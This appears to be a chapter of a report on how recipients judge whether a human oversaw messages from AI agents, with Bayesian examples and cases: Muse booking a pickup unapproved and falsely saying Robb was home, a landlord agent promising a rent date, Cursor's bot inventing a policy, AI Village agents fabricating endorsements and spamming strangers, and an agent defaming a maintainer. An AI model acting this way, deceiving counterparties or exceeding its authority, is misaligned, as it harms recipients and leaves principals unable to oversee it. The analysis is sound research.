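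The court based its conclusion on what Uber could show, and the employees may have done more than the evidence revealed. Metikoš's *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023) summarises European guidelines that require a reviewer to have both the authority and the competence to change the decision. Even after winning, the drivers had trouble getting the information the court had ordered Uber to provide. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that a court imposed €584,000 in penalties in October 2023 because Uber had not complied.

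### How much a signature should change a recipient's mind

Bayes' rule shows how far a cue should move a recipient's estimate. For a signature, it can be written as follows:

P(checked | signed) = P(signed | checked) × P(checked) ÷ P(signed)

The left side is the probability that a human checked a message, given that the message is signed. P(checked), often called the base rate, is the share of all messages that a human checks, and P(signed) is the share of all messages that are signed.

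Suppose a letting agency sends 1,000 messages and its staff check 300 of them. The signature "Best wishes, Priya" appears on 80% of the checked messages and 8% of the unchecked ones. So 240 checked and 56 unchecked messages are signed, and the chance that a human checked a signed message is 240 out of 296, or 81%. If the signature were equally common on both kinds, as with the school secretary's emails, the tenant could learn nothing from it, and the chance would stay at 30%.

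Different numbers give different results:

| Messages a human checks | Checked messages with the signature | Unchecked messages with the signature | Chance that a human checked a signed message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| 30% | 80% | 40% | 46% |
| 30% | 80% | 8% | 81% |
| 30% | 8% | 0.8% | 81% |
| 30% | 40% | 80% | 18% |
| 5% | 80% | 8% | 34% |

With a fixed base rate, how informative a cue is when it appears depends only on the ratio between the two middle columns. A cue that appears on 8% of checked messages is then as informative as one that appears on 80%, if each is ten times rarer on unchecked messages. The common cue is still more useful overall because its absence is also informative. If it appears on 80% of checked messages and 8% of unchecked ones, the chance that a human checked a message without it falls to about 9%.

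A signature can even be evidence that no human checked a message. This is true if 40% of checked messages and 80% of unchecked ones are signed, which could happen at an agency whose software signs most of its messages while its staff often forget to sign theirs. And where humans check only 5% of messages, a signed message is more likely than not to be unchecked, even if signatures are ten times as common on checked messages.

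A cue remains evidence of human involvement as long as it is hard to produce without a human. The interview with the fourth Uber driver was good evidence because fraud-detection software could not conduct one. A voice agent now could, so a phone call about a driver's case is weaker evidence today.

The tenant also needs to know how closely Priya reads. In the more favourable case, a signed message has an 81% chance of having been checked. If the message contains an error, and Priya catches errors as often as the doctors in the simulation did, about one time in three, there is a 27% chance that she caught it before sending. If she is only as attentive as Anthropic's testers, the chance is 11%.

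## What happens when someone makes a deal with an agent its principal is not watching?

In three cases from 2025 and 2026, people relied on messages that apparently no human had checked. A man in Toronto drove across the city to buy a keyboard, a tenant in Raleigh, North Carolina, believed she had until the end of the month to pay her rent, and customers of a software company believed in a rule that did not exist.

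### A keyboard in Toronto

Muse, a personal AI agent that Meta launched in September 2026, can work in a user's apps and negotiate for them. Late that month, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let it handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day as an experiment. He said he went into it "like a guinea pig" (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*).

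One of the listings was a small Logitech keyboard. CSDN's *让AI卖个70元的键盘，结果它把陌生人招上门了*, a Chinese account based on screenshots that Robb published, gives the price as 15 Canadian dollars. A buyer offered less, and Muse accepted. The rest of the evening can be pieced together from those screenshots and from what Muse later told Robb, as reported in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026).

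| Time | What the buyer saw | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Before the visit | An accepted offer, an address and a pickup time between 8 and 10pm | Muse had agreed to the sale without telling Robb |
| 9:15pm | No answer when he messaged from outside the building | Robb was out and did not know that anyone was coming |
| 9:27pm | "Yep I'm here!" | Muse had sent an automatic reply |
| 9:38pm | Still nobody at the door, so he left and gave Robb a negative rating | Robb still did not know about the sale |
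| 10:27pm | An apology explaining that something had come up, with an offer to try another day | Muse told Robb that it had sent an apology, but CSDN credits this one to Robb |

The buyer seems to have inferred that Robb had agreed to the sale and was at home. According to CSDN, before leaving he asked why the seller had wasted his time if he didn't want to sell, which is what someone would write to a person who was ignoring him. He also could not have known who wrote the apology. If Muse wrote it, the excuse that something had come up was false too.

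He lost half an hour driving there, 23 minutes outside the building, and presumably another half hour getting home. Robb got the bad rating, and a stranger now knew where he lived, though the building has security. The two men later made amends.

The buyer made the drive because Muse had given him an appointment. The message that attracted much of the attention, "Yep I'm here!", came 12 minutes after he arrived, so it can account for only the last 11 minutes of his wait. A rule that Muse must get Robb's approval before agreeing to a pickup would have prevented the wasted trip, because Robb could have refused or made sure he was at home. Telling the buyer that he was dealing with an AI might not have helped, since he could still have assumed that Robb had approved the appointment.

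### What Robb had authorised

Robb had entered his building's address as the pickup location and chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). He expected Muse to check with him again before it accepted an offer or arranged a visit. When he later reviewed the activity with Meta, he learned that the permission covered a reply template containing his address.

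The seller, who reviews technology for a living, was also wrong about whether the agent was supervised. He thought he would approve the important steps, but he had chosen a setting that let the agent take them alone.

David Singleton, an executive on the Muse team, first responded publicly that Meta's investigations of similar reports had consistently found that Muse was following direct instructions and had correctly asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse had not asked him about this sale until the buyer was there. After reviewing the case, Singleton said that Meta had found "no breach of privacy controls". Both men could be right, because Robb had approved automatic messages in general but had never approved this sale. But Meta's finding concerns Robb's settings, which the buyer had not agreed to and could not see.

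According to Robb, Meta intends to make the permission prompt clearer. That should help sellers understand what they are allowing, but it will help buyers only if sellers then choose to approve pickups themselves.

EconoTimes notes that Meta describes separate checks for some of Muse's actions, such as sending email and making purchases. Software can easily recognise a purchase because it goes through a payment system, but Muse made its commitment to the buyer in an ordinary chat message, which it already had permission to send. A system that asks for approval tool by tool will miss such promises unless it also checks the content of messages. Arntz (2026), in *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home*, similarly warns that an agent may treat permission to reply as permission to commit its user to a meeting.

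After the failed pickup, Robb told Muse never to agree to another one without checking with him. This was only a typed instruction, and Muse did not always follow his instructions. When he was selling another item, it apparently suggested that he would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged that error to Grantham-Philips but did not comment further. Robb has since disconnected Muse from most of his apps.

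### Overdue rent in Raleigh

*Chatbots are becoming a new reality for renters* (Bisaha, 2026) reports that landlords have also begun using AI to deal with tenants. In December 2025, Colony Townhome Apartments in Raleigh told residents that a new AI agent called Olivia could handle questions about rent and maintenance. Olivia's messages are normally supposed to carry an AI label, according to *Landlord’s AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal* (Landymore, 2026), which draws on reporting by the local broadcaster WRAL.

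Laura Mack, one of the tenants, owed $3,934.17 in November 2026. According to *Woman Evicted After Landlord's AI Assistant Allegedly Said She Could Delay $3,934* (DRMahfouz, 2026), she received an email on 8 November asking when she could pay, and she answered that she intended to pay at the end of the month. The reply was "Paying on November 30, the last day of the month, works". She received an eviction notice on 16 November and lost her home on 19 November, 11 days before the agreed date.

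The emails were signed "Best regards, Colony Townhome Apartments" and had no AI label. One also had a sympathetic note about a hole in Mack's downstairs bathroom ceiling. She told WRAL she thought the writer was "someone from the office because all my information was in there". She reasonably inferred that the office knew about her new payment date and had accepted it.

Who wrote the emails is less certain. Mack says when she confronted the leasing office, an employee told her Olivia had written them and granted the extension by mistake. The landlord has not publicly confirmed this. If the employee was right, Olivia made a promise that the staff apparently did not know about. If a person wrote the emails, the office broke a promise one of its own employees had made, and the case has little to do with AI agents.

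The missing label may have made Mack's mistake more likely because Olivia's messages normally have one. Suppose an AI writes 800 of an office's 1,000 emails and labels 95% of them. Staff write the other 200. That leaves 40 of the AI's emails unlabelled, so an unlabelled email has an 83% chance of coming from a person (200 out of 240). If the office labelled nothing, the chance would be 20%. Each failure is more misleading when the labelling usually works, at least to tenants who know about the system.

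Mack lost her home and moved into a hotel, but it is hard to tell how much of this the email caused. She was already nearly $4,000 behind. Tenants in North Carolina normally have ten days to appeal against an eviction judgment before they can be removed, so if the landlord followed the usual process, the case was probably well advanced by 8 November. If so, the email may have deprived her of the last few days in which she could have borrowed the money, appealed or found somewhere else to live. Mack told WRAL, "If you told me till the 30th, I'll get out by the 30th."

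It would have helped most if someone at the landlord's office had read the correspondence before going ahead with the eviction. Jim Burgin, a state senator who has proposed an AI disclosure law, made the same point to WRAL. This check would have worked whether Olivia or an employee wrote the email. The staff would have found the agreed date and could have waited 11 days, or at least told Mack immediately that the email was a mistake. She would have kept her home until the 30th only if they honoured the date, and she would have had to pay to stay longer.

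An AI label on the email might have prompted Mack to call the office. But the landlord had told residents that Olivia could handle questions about rent, so an email accepting Mack's date could have seemed just as official with the label.

Mack was still fighting the eviction in court on 2 December, when *Woman Evicted Due To Rent Agreement Made By AI Chatbot* (Hill, 2026) reported on the case. No ruling has been reported. Whether the email bound the landlord is a separate legal question.

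### An invented rule at Cursor

Wang and colleagues include an April 2025 incident involving "Sam", Cursor's AI support agent. Some users had found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. When one of them asked the company's support address why, "Sam" invented a single-device policy and presented it as a security measure. The user posted about this on Reddit, where other customers took it as confirmation of a new policy. Many programmers work on several machines, and some customers announced that they were cancelling.

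Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, corrected the answer on Reddit, saying it came from an AI support bot. On the forum Hacker News, he apologised, attributed the logouts to a bug, and said the company had refunded the user and would now label AI replies to support emails. He described AI-assisted replies as a "first filter" for those emails, which suggests that nobody had read Sam's answer before it went out, although he did not say so.

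The customers lost time, and some gave up a tool they might otherwise have kept. Many of them had never written to Sam and were relying on another customer's post. Cursor, the principal, also lost subscriptions because of its agent's mistake.

This probably wouldn't have happened if an employee had had to approve any reply that stated a company rule. The doctors who reviewed AI drafts often missed serious errors, but those errors could be hard to spot in a plausible reply, whereas a support worker who looked for the one-device policy would have found nothing. With Cursor's solution, a label, customers know to be more careful, but they would still need to ask someone who knew whether the rule was real.

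### Comparing the three

Press reports can't show how common such losses are. Muse had more than 10 million downloads by 18 November, according to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026). If a thousand buyers had wasted an evening because of it, that would be one for every 10,000 downloads, and most would probably have blamed an unreliable seller. The Toronto buyer's wasted trip became news because Robb, who had an audience, found out what had happened and published the messages. Singleton mentioned "similar reports", which indicates that Meta had investigated other complaints about Muse, but he did not say how many or whether any involved a sale. On the other hand, journalists choose striking stories, and an eviction is much more newsworthy than a rent extension that an AI arranged correctly.

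Who could have prevented the loss depended partly on the type of principal. Robb was a consumer with no staff, and he depended on Meta's permission prompts to tell him what his agent might do. Cursor and, if Mack's account is right, her landlord had each put an AI on an official channel. They could decide what it was allowed to promise, and they had employees who could read its messages. The landlord also had eight days between the email and the eviction notice, while Muse arranged Robb's sale and the pickup within a day.

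The size of the loss did not depend on how many mistakes the agent made. Muse accepted a price its principal had not seen, gave out his address and falsely claimed that he was at home, but the buyer lost only an evening. In Raleigh, a tenant may have lost her last chance to avoid eviction because of a single sentence about a payment date. A business that can't check every message would do better to choose which ones to check based on what the recipient is likely to do after reading them. For example, it should check a promise about rent before it goes out, but it can probably risk a wrong answer about parking.

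It also mattered whether the counterparty could reach a human who knew the truth. The Toronto buyer tried to check by sending a message from outside the building, but Muse answered that too. Cursor's customers complained in public, where one of the founders saw the complaints and corrected the mistake. Mack had her landlord's agreement in writing and no obvious reason to question it. If she had phoned the leasing office on 8 November and a person had answered, she might have learned of the mistake in time.

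## What can a business tell about an agent that phones it or shops on its site?

All three cases involved individuals who were misled while dealing with someone else's agent. Businesses face the same problem when their customers use agents, but have less time to investigate. A receptionist decides in a minute or two whether to hold an appointment, and an online shop may accept an order automatically.

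### Agents on the phone

In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, an AI that phoned hair salons and restaurants to make bookings. Its voice sounded human, and it did not tell the people who answered that it was an AI. Faisal reports in *Google's Gemini Can Now Phone Businesses for You* (2026) that the demonstration raised questions about whether they knew, and that Duplex has identified itself as automated since its first public tests. But in 2019 the New York Times reported that human callers had made some Duplex calls and taken over others, so even a restaurant that knew about Duplex could not be sure whether a human was involved in a call from it.

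Call for Me, one of two ways Google's Gemini assistant can now phone a business, launched in September 2026 and runs on the user's Pixel phone. According to *Gemini Can Now Make Phone Calls for You, Canada Has to Wait* (Blake, 2026), Gemini first shows the user the task, the number and the information it will share, and the user must tap a button to start the call. Gemini then introduces itself as an AI assistant calling on the user's behalf, gives the user's name and discloses that it is recording. The user can read a live transcript, listen in, or press "Take over" and speak. If the user takes over, Gemini announces her before leaving the call.

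That announcement is an unusually good sign of supervision because it comes at the moment a human joins the conversation. Without it, the receptionist can tell very little about whether anyone is supervising, since the customer may be silently following the whole call or not following it at all.

The other way is Tasks in Gemini, which Google began offering in six countries on 17 November. A user describes an errand in ordinary language, and Gemini can phone the business if it doesn't take online bookings. The person who answers hears that an automated system is calling from Google. Faisal says Duplex used to need a separately trained model for each kind of call, but the new version can adapt when a receptionist offers a different time. This should help it complete more bookings, but also gives it more chances to accept something the user would have refused.

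Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) describes Google's own example, in which an executive asked Gemini to book an early Friday service for the family car. Gemini phoned the two closest dealerships at the same time and waited on hold. It told the dealership right away that it was an AI. The whole errand, including adding the appointment to his calendar, took less than five minutes. Nobody can follow two phone conversations at once, so at least one dealership was presumably talking to an agent whose user was not listening.

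On a help page for businesses, Google says the automated calls it makes for users of Search and Maps are "monitored and recorded for quality assurance". The word "monitored" could mislead even a careful receptionist into thinking that somebody is listening and could step in. In many call centres, quality assurance means that a supervisor reviews a sample of recordings later. A recording may help settle a dispute about what the agent agreed to, but it doesn't let anyone intervene during the call.

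On 12 November, Meta made Muse's phone-calling feature available to all its paying US subscribers. Muse can schedule appointments, make reservations and wait on hold, as Bell reports in *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (2026). It is less clear what Muse tells the person who answers, or whether the user can listen in or take over. Muse gives the user a transcript and a summary after the call, so an attentive user could spot a mistake, but only after Muse has made the booking.

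### When the caller is a person after all

Call-centre workers made some of the calls that users asked Meta's AI agent Muse to make. *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, September 2026) quotes an internal Meta post announcing that Muse could now "hand requests to a trained human agent", who would place the call. Meta enabled the test for half of its employees, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Muse AI used human contractors for some calls* (2026), which draws on reporting by Reuters. One tester found out only afterwards that a person had made the call, and worried about the information they had shared because they had assumed only an AI would see it.

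It is not known how often Muse handed a call to a contractor, or how the contractors introduced themselves. If they gave the impression that Muse was calling, a business could have wrongly assumed that no human was on the line, which is the opposite of the Toronto buyer's mistake. A receptionist who thinks she is talking to software may hang up, or leave out a complicated condition because she doubts the software will understand it.

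Even a human caller offers less protection than a business might expect. A contractor phoning for a customer can notice that the price is higher than the one on the website and stop before accepting it. But she has never met the customer and may not know whether he would pay the higher price. If she accepts it, he knows no more about the price than if an AI had accepted it.

### Agents in the customer's browser

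A phone agent has to speak, so its developer can make it introduce itself, but an agent in a web browser only has to click and type. When a customer logs in to an online shop, the site gives her browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each request so that the site can recognise her. An agent working in that browser sends the same cookie from the same computer and can use her saved address and card, so it looks to the shop like a returning customer.

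The Assistant, an agent in the AI company Perplexity's Comet browser, works this way. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes a court's description of it. When a user asks for an item on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Amazon never receives the screenshots because they go from the user's computer to Perplexity.

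A browser normally identifies itself to each site with a line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity declined to give its agent, the Assistant, a string that would have let Amazon identify and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law. It alleged that the Assistant was shopping in customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, in breach of Amazon's terms. Perplexity replied that the Assistant acts as the user. If that is right, the customer's permission to use her own account also covers the agent, and the agent doesn't have to identify itself as an AI.

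On 9 March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court thought Amazon's authorisation was necessary whether or not the customers had given theirs. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the order and then overturned it on 4 August. It held that the user is the one who accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help, so Amazon was unlikely to win its claim that Perplexity had accessed it unlawfully. This was the first federal appeals court ruling on how the law applies to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

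Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. On 10 September the court left the August ruling in place, MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the lower court. According to Retail Insight Network, the appeals judges limited their decision to the evidence they had so far and did not rule on liability in other legal contexts.

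The judges decided who is accessing Amazon, not whether that person is paying attention. They pointed out that the Assistant cannot work wholly independently because it relies on direction from the user. But a user can give that direction in one sentence and then leave the room. In law she is still the one visiting the shop, even though nobody is there to see the warnings it displays.

If Perplexity had given its agent a distinctive user-agent string, as Amazon asked, Amazon would have known that an AI was shopping, but not whether the customer was there watching. The string would be the same whether she watched every click or had gone to bed.

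### Why an agent's developer might prefer not to say

Amazon wanted to identify the Assistant to block it, which gave Perplexity a reason to refuse to identify it. Many businesses hang up on AI callers, according to a TechCrunch report that Owen cites in *What Muse's paid-only AI phone calls mean for you* (2026). If phone agents that introduce themselves as AI complete fewer bookings, their developers also have a reason to make the introduction shorter or vaguer.

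A business that doesn't want these calls can tell Google's system to stop during a call or change a setting in its Google profile. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Auto Opting Businesses Into Google Assistant Calls Over Duplex* (February 2019) found that Google had switched the calls on by default. The Decoder suggests that opting out may become expensive as more customers use agents. It could also exclude people who have good reasons to use one, such as those who can't easily speak on the phone. In *AI Agents Hit The Phones*, Loosemore (2026) asks whether British services might have to accept an agent's call as a "reasonable adjustment", a change that the Equality Act requires for disabled people.

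A business might be more willing to deal with agents if it could tell which ones a human was supervising. If it refuses every AI caller, it turns away even the customers who are listening in on the call.

### What the business needs to find out

Supervision matters to a business mostly when something is wrong, partly because someone might correct an order before the business acts on it. A shop that sells phone chargers can usually take back a mistaken order and resell the item, but an engraver who has put the wrong name on a watch can't, so he has much more reason to find out whether the customer saw the spelling.

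A business may also rely on someone reading what it displays. Shops put warnings such as "final sale" or "does not fit 2019 models" next to the button, assuming that the person clicking will see them. An agent may process the warning without mentioning it to the user. Gemini's users can set a spending limit, and Faisal reports that Gemini asks for confirmation before important steps such as a purchase. A $60 limit would stop an $80 order but not a $50 order for a part that doesn't fit. The user could catch that mistake if the confirmation request included the shop's warning, but the shop doesn't know whether it did.

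Refusals can also get lost or distorted before they reach the customer. Marqii, which sells software to restaurants, gives a hypothetical example in which an AI calls to ask about the waiting list and the staff say they handle it only through their app. The AI reports that the restaurant "isn't accepting waitlist inquiries", and the customer eats somewhere else. If she had been listening, she could have opened the app. The restaurant would probably never find out why she didn't come.

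### One booking, with and without the customer

Suppose Maya asks a phone agent to book her car in for a service on Friday morning. The dealership has a slot at 8am but needs to keep the car until 5pm. Maya needs the car at 3pm to collect her children, which she did not think to tell the agent. The receptionist cannot tell from the agent's introduction whether Maya is following the call.

| | Maya is following the call | Nobody is following the call |
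|---|---|---|
| The receptionist offers Friday at 8am and mentions the 5pm collection | Maya takes over and asks for another day | The agent accepts, because the time fits its instructions |
| After the call | The dealership has a Saturday booking that suits her | Maya gets a summary with the time of the appointment but not the collection time |
| On Thursday | The dealership gives the Friday slot to someone else | The dealership turns another customer away |
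| On Friday at 8am | A mechanic starts on the other customer's car | Maya learns about the 5pm collection at the counter and drives off |

The dealership did nothing wrong in either case. It stated the condition clearly, and the caller agreed to it.

The receptionist could ask whether Maya is available to confirm. If the agent is Call for Me and Maya is listening, she can join immediately, and the receptionist will know she has heard the terms. If nobody joins, the receptionist can still take the booking but should treat it as provisional.

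She could also text the terms to Maya and ask for a reply. Suppose that an empty slot costs the dealership $150, that one in ten unattended bookings fails like this one, and that a text prevents half of those failures. Each text then saves an average of $7.50 on an unattended booking and nothing on an attended one. If a text costs $1 of staff time, it is worth sending when more than about 13% of users ($1 ÷ $7.50) are not following their agents' calls. The dealership therefore needs only a rough estimate of how common supervision is to decide whether to send texts.

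The text helps only if Maya reads it herself. If her agent can also answer her messages, it may confirm the booking, much as Muse assured the Toronto buyer that someone was there. A phone call to Maya would be harder for the agent to intercept, unless an agent also answers her phone. Cryptographic identification and signed payment permissions could give businesses firmer evidence, but the receptionist has neither on an ordinary phone call.

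## What do emails and posts from unsupervised agents cost the people who receive them?

A receptionist who doubts an agent's booking can text the customer, and the dealership makes money if the booking is genuine. Someone who gets an unsolicited email from an agent may have no customer to text and nothing to gain, but still has to decide whether to read, check or answer it. In several well-documented cases, the recipient knew that an AI was involved but could not tell whether a human had looked at the message before it was sent, or whom to hold responsible for it.

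### An endorsement that never happened

AI Village is a public experiment run by the nonprofit Sage and documented on the website AI Digest. AI agents built on models from several companies each get a computer, an email account and access to a group chat. The organisers regularly set them a new goal, and on 20 October 2025 it was "Reduce global poverty as much as you can". The agents then worked "almost entirely autonomously", according to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025).

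One agent, Claude Opus 4.1, built a tool to show people which benefits they might qualify for. Reddit blocked the agents when they tried to advertise it there, so they began emailing charities, more than 50 of them on the first day. The next day they sent follow-ups with "TODAY ONLY" deadlines.

Only one charity, Heifer International, gave the agents a real answer, and two different employees there turned them down. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, AI Digest's own account of the emails, describes how the agents used these refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed that Heifer had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that they now had "social proof". In later emails, the agents claimed that Heifer found the tool valuable, then that a senior director had tested it, and eventually that Heifer was "deploying globally". Opus 4.1 made that last claim even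 though its own notes recorded Heifer's refusal.

Over two weeks, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, some to charities and others to journalists and podcast hosts about a word puzzle the agents had made. To promote the puzzle, they made up testimonials, user numbers and teachers who used it in class. Most of the emails contained false statements. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had also made up most of the addresses, not because a supervisor stopped the rest. Another agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sent seven emails, which Tekofsky found truthful.

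A charity that wanted to check the claim about Heifer would have had to ask Heifer, so one false sentence could take up two organisations' time. Anyone at AI Village who had read Heifer's replies could have seen in seconds that the claim was false.

The claim also persisted after the campaign ended. In a summary on AI Digest's timeline, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that first misread the refusal, wrote that Heifer "had at least reviewed the screener". Tekofsky found only that Heifer could not accept the request and had a complex selection procedure. The summary has a warning that it might contain inaccuracies, but a reader would need to find Tekofsky's article to learn that the claim about the screener is one of them.

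### A thank-you note to Rob Pike

On 22 December the organisers asked the agents to do as many "random acts of kindness" as they could by the end of the week. Under the rules in the kickoff message, published in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), an act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The agents mostly sent thank-you emails and carefully checked that each one appeared in the "Sent" folder. By Christmas Day they had counted 157 acts, although only one recipient, who runs a chair-caning business in Canada, had clearly welcomed the message. These figures come from another summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they may not be exact.

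One email went to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go and the text standard UTF-8. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used AI Village's public logs to reconstruct what happened. Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address in the data behind a code change on the code-sharing site GitHub, then emailed him six paragraphs praising his work. Pike wrote in an online response, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry."

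Pike knew that an AI had written to him because the sender's name was "Claude Opus 4.5 Model" and the email ended with a notice that he was interacting with an AI system. The disclosure did nothing to settle his objection, and it misled some other people about who was responsible. Willison saw comments from people who were angry with Anthropic, which makes Claude but had no part in running the experiment.

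Willison's main objection was that agents were writing to strangers "without any human review", and he thought the organisers had missed this point when they discussed the errors in the earlier emails. The email to Pike seems to have been accurate, so a reviewer who checked only for mistakes would probably have let it through. To stop the email, the reviewer would also have had to ask whether Pike wanted it. Even then, AI Village's staff might have approved it. Adam Binksmith, the project's co-creator, replied to Willison that the reception had been "more negative than we would have predicted".

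Binksmith said the agents had email accounts so that the project could test them on real tasks, such as running an online store. He thought the emails had wasted little time, but conceded that he should probably have changed the agents' instructions during the poverty campaign. On 26 December he told them not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. By then Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, had replied "Stop" to the thank-you email he received. The agents began preparing code contributions to open-source projects instead, and Binksmith banned those later the same day.

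His rule is only a typed instruction. Willison first wondered why the organisers did not just switch off the email accounts, then realised that an agent with open access to a computer could sign up for a free account elsewhere.

### An attack on a volunteer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. Willison (2026) quotes the agent's reply, which included the line "Judge the code, not the coder" and linked to a blog post of about 1,100 words. The post accused Shambaugh by name of prejudice and gatekeeping.

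Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, to limit the work for its volunteers. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives a second reason. He had set aside a problem for beginners so that a new programmer could learn from it. Describing it and measuring the possible gain took him longer than fixing it would have, and that effort would have been wasted on an agent.

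Shambaugh knew he was dealing with an AI agent, but nobody came forward as its operator for six days. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, someone did so anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". The operator's statement, which Shambaugh quotes in a later post, describes very little supervision. The operator had told the agent to find bugs, propose fixes, respond to comments and blog frequently about its work, so that the operator could read the blog instead of getting messages. When the agent reported a comment anyway, the operator usually replied something like "you respond, dont ask me".

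The agent was therefore bringing at least some decisions to a human, who left them to the agent. The operator says they did not order the attack or read it before the agent published it. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional" but left it running. One line of the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the surrounding lines suggest that the operator left out a "not".

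Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction or approval. His reasons are that the original proposal, the attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and that the agent researched and wrote the long posts faster than a person could have. He estimates a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, since the operator is anonymous, waited six days and supplied no private logs. He estimates a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent.

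Shambaugh argues that an agent's precise degree of autonomy changes little for the people such attacks target. It does affect what would have prevented this attack. A rule that a human must approve every post might have stopped it if nobody was watching the agent, but would not have helped if the operator wanted the attack, because the operator would have approved the post.

The post persuaded some readers. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked to the agent's blog instead of to his account or the original discussion. He doesn't think those readers were foolish, since checking every claim they come across would take too long. The post also stayed online after the agent apologised for it.

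Then the news site Ars Technica covered the story and attributed several sentences to Shambaugh that he had never written. He guessed that a reporter had asked a chatbot for quotations, and that it made some up because his site blocks AI tools. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotes. Quotation marks in a news article also suggest human supervision, since readers assume that a journalist has checked the words inside them.

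According to a passage quoted by the blog AI Weirdness, Shambaugh also worried that an employer's AI might someday find the post and report that he was a prejudiced hypocrite, without asking him about it as a person might. No one has reported this happening.

Shambaugh had no good way to complain. The agent had its own accounts and switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. Its GitHub account became inactive after the operator came forward and Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down. AI Village was much easier to hold to account, because its emails gave the project's web address and anyone could read the logs.

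An agent's false statement is easier to correct when someone can reach the agent or its principal. In 2026 an AI Village agent raising money for charity announced that the previous year's agents had collected $232. After someone pointed out that the total was about $1,984, the agent added a prominent correction to the post, now titled gemini-3-1-pro, in *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*

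### Agents that introduce themselves as autonomous

In late February, Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, received an email with the subject line "A note from an unusual reader". It opened with questions about his recent paper on AI consciousness. In the second paragraph, the sender introduced itself as a language model "running as a stateful autonomous agent". This disclosed that the sender was an AI, and the word "autonomous" also suggested that no human was directing it.

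The claim appears to have been true. Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you* reports that Alexander Yue, a student at Stanford University, had built the agent in 306 lines of code and told it to decide for itself what to do. Shevlin could not have learned this from the email. Nobody traced the agent to Yue, who came forward after most of a month.

Unlike Pike, Shevlin was impressed, perhaps because the agent had engaged closely with his work instead of praising his career. He wrote back, but the agent could not read his reply, possibly because of an error, and the conversation ended. He lost little, but people who write a long answer to an agent, or ask it to correct a mistake, also can't know whether anyone will read their message.

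The security expert Bruce Schneier published two similar emails in September 2026. The author of the first introduced itself as "an autonomous Claude instance, not a person operating one". In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, a reader asked how autonomous such agents really are, since people sometimes pretend to be agents. Schneier answered "Possibly", and added that both emails read like AI, though a person could have approved every word.

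It is reasonable to suspect that a human is behind a supposedly autonomous agent. Shambaugh cites an estimate from Tsinghua University that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. People also have reasons to lie about supervision. They can make an agent's messages seem more reliable by claiming that a human supervises it, or deny responsibility for the agent by claiming that nobody does.

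### Cheap to send, slow to read

AI Weirdness received six emails from one agent within a minute. If each email takes 20 seconds to skim and delete, an agent sending at that rate uses up two minutes of other people's time for every minute it runs. If one recipient in twenty also spends ten minutes checking a claim or writing back, the total rises to five minutes.

At that rate, AI Village's 157 acts of kindness would have taken up a little over two hours of their recipients' time in total, so Binksmith was probably right that the wasted time was minimal. But other people can run larger campaigns of the same kind. Sloan (2026), in *Laying it on thick*, reports a sharp increase in emails that appear to come from prompts asking an AI to find 500 people and send each a customised message promoting a project. The emails from one such prompt would take up nearly seven hours.

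Sloan's examples are emails sent from people's own accounts, and he considers them dishonest because the connections they draw between the recipient and the project are forced. A message that mentioned your work used to show that the sender had spent time on you. *Agentic Email* (Fowler, 2026) describes people who have agents draft some replies for approval and send others without it, all from the same account.

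Approving each message also takes the sender's time. A person who spends 20 seconds reading each email can approve only three a minute, and will probably give up long before reaching 500. Human review therefore limits how many messages a person is willing to send, which can protect recipients even if the reviewer never catches an error.

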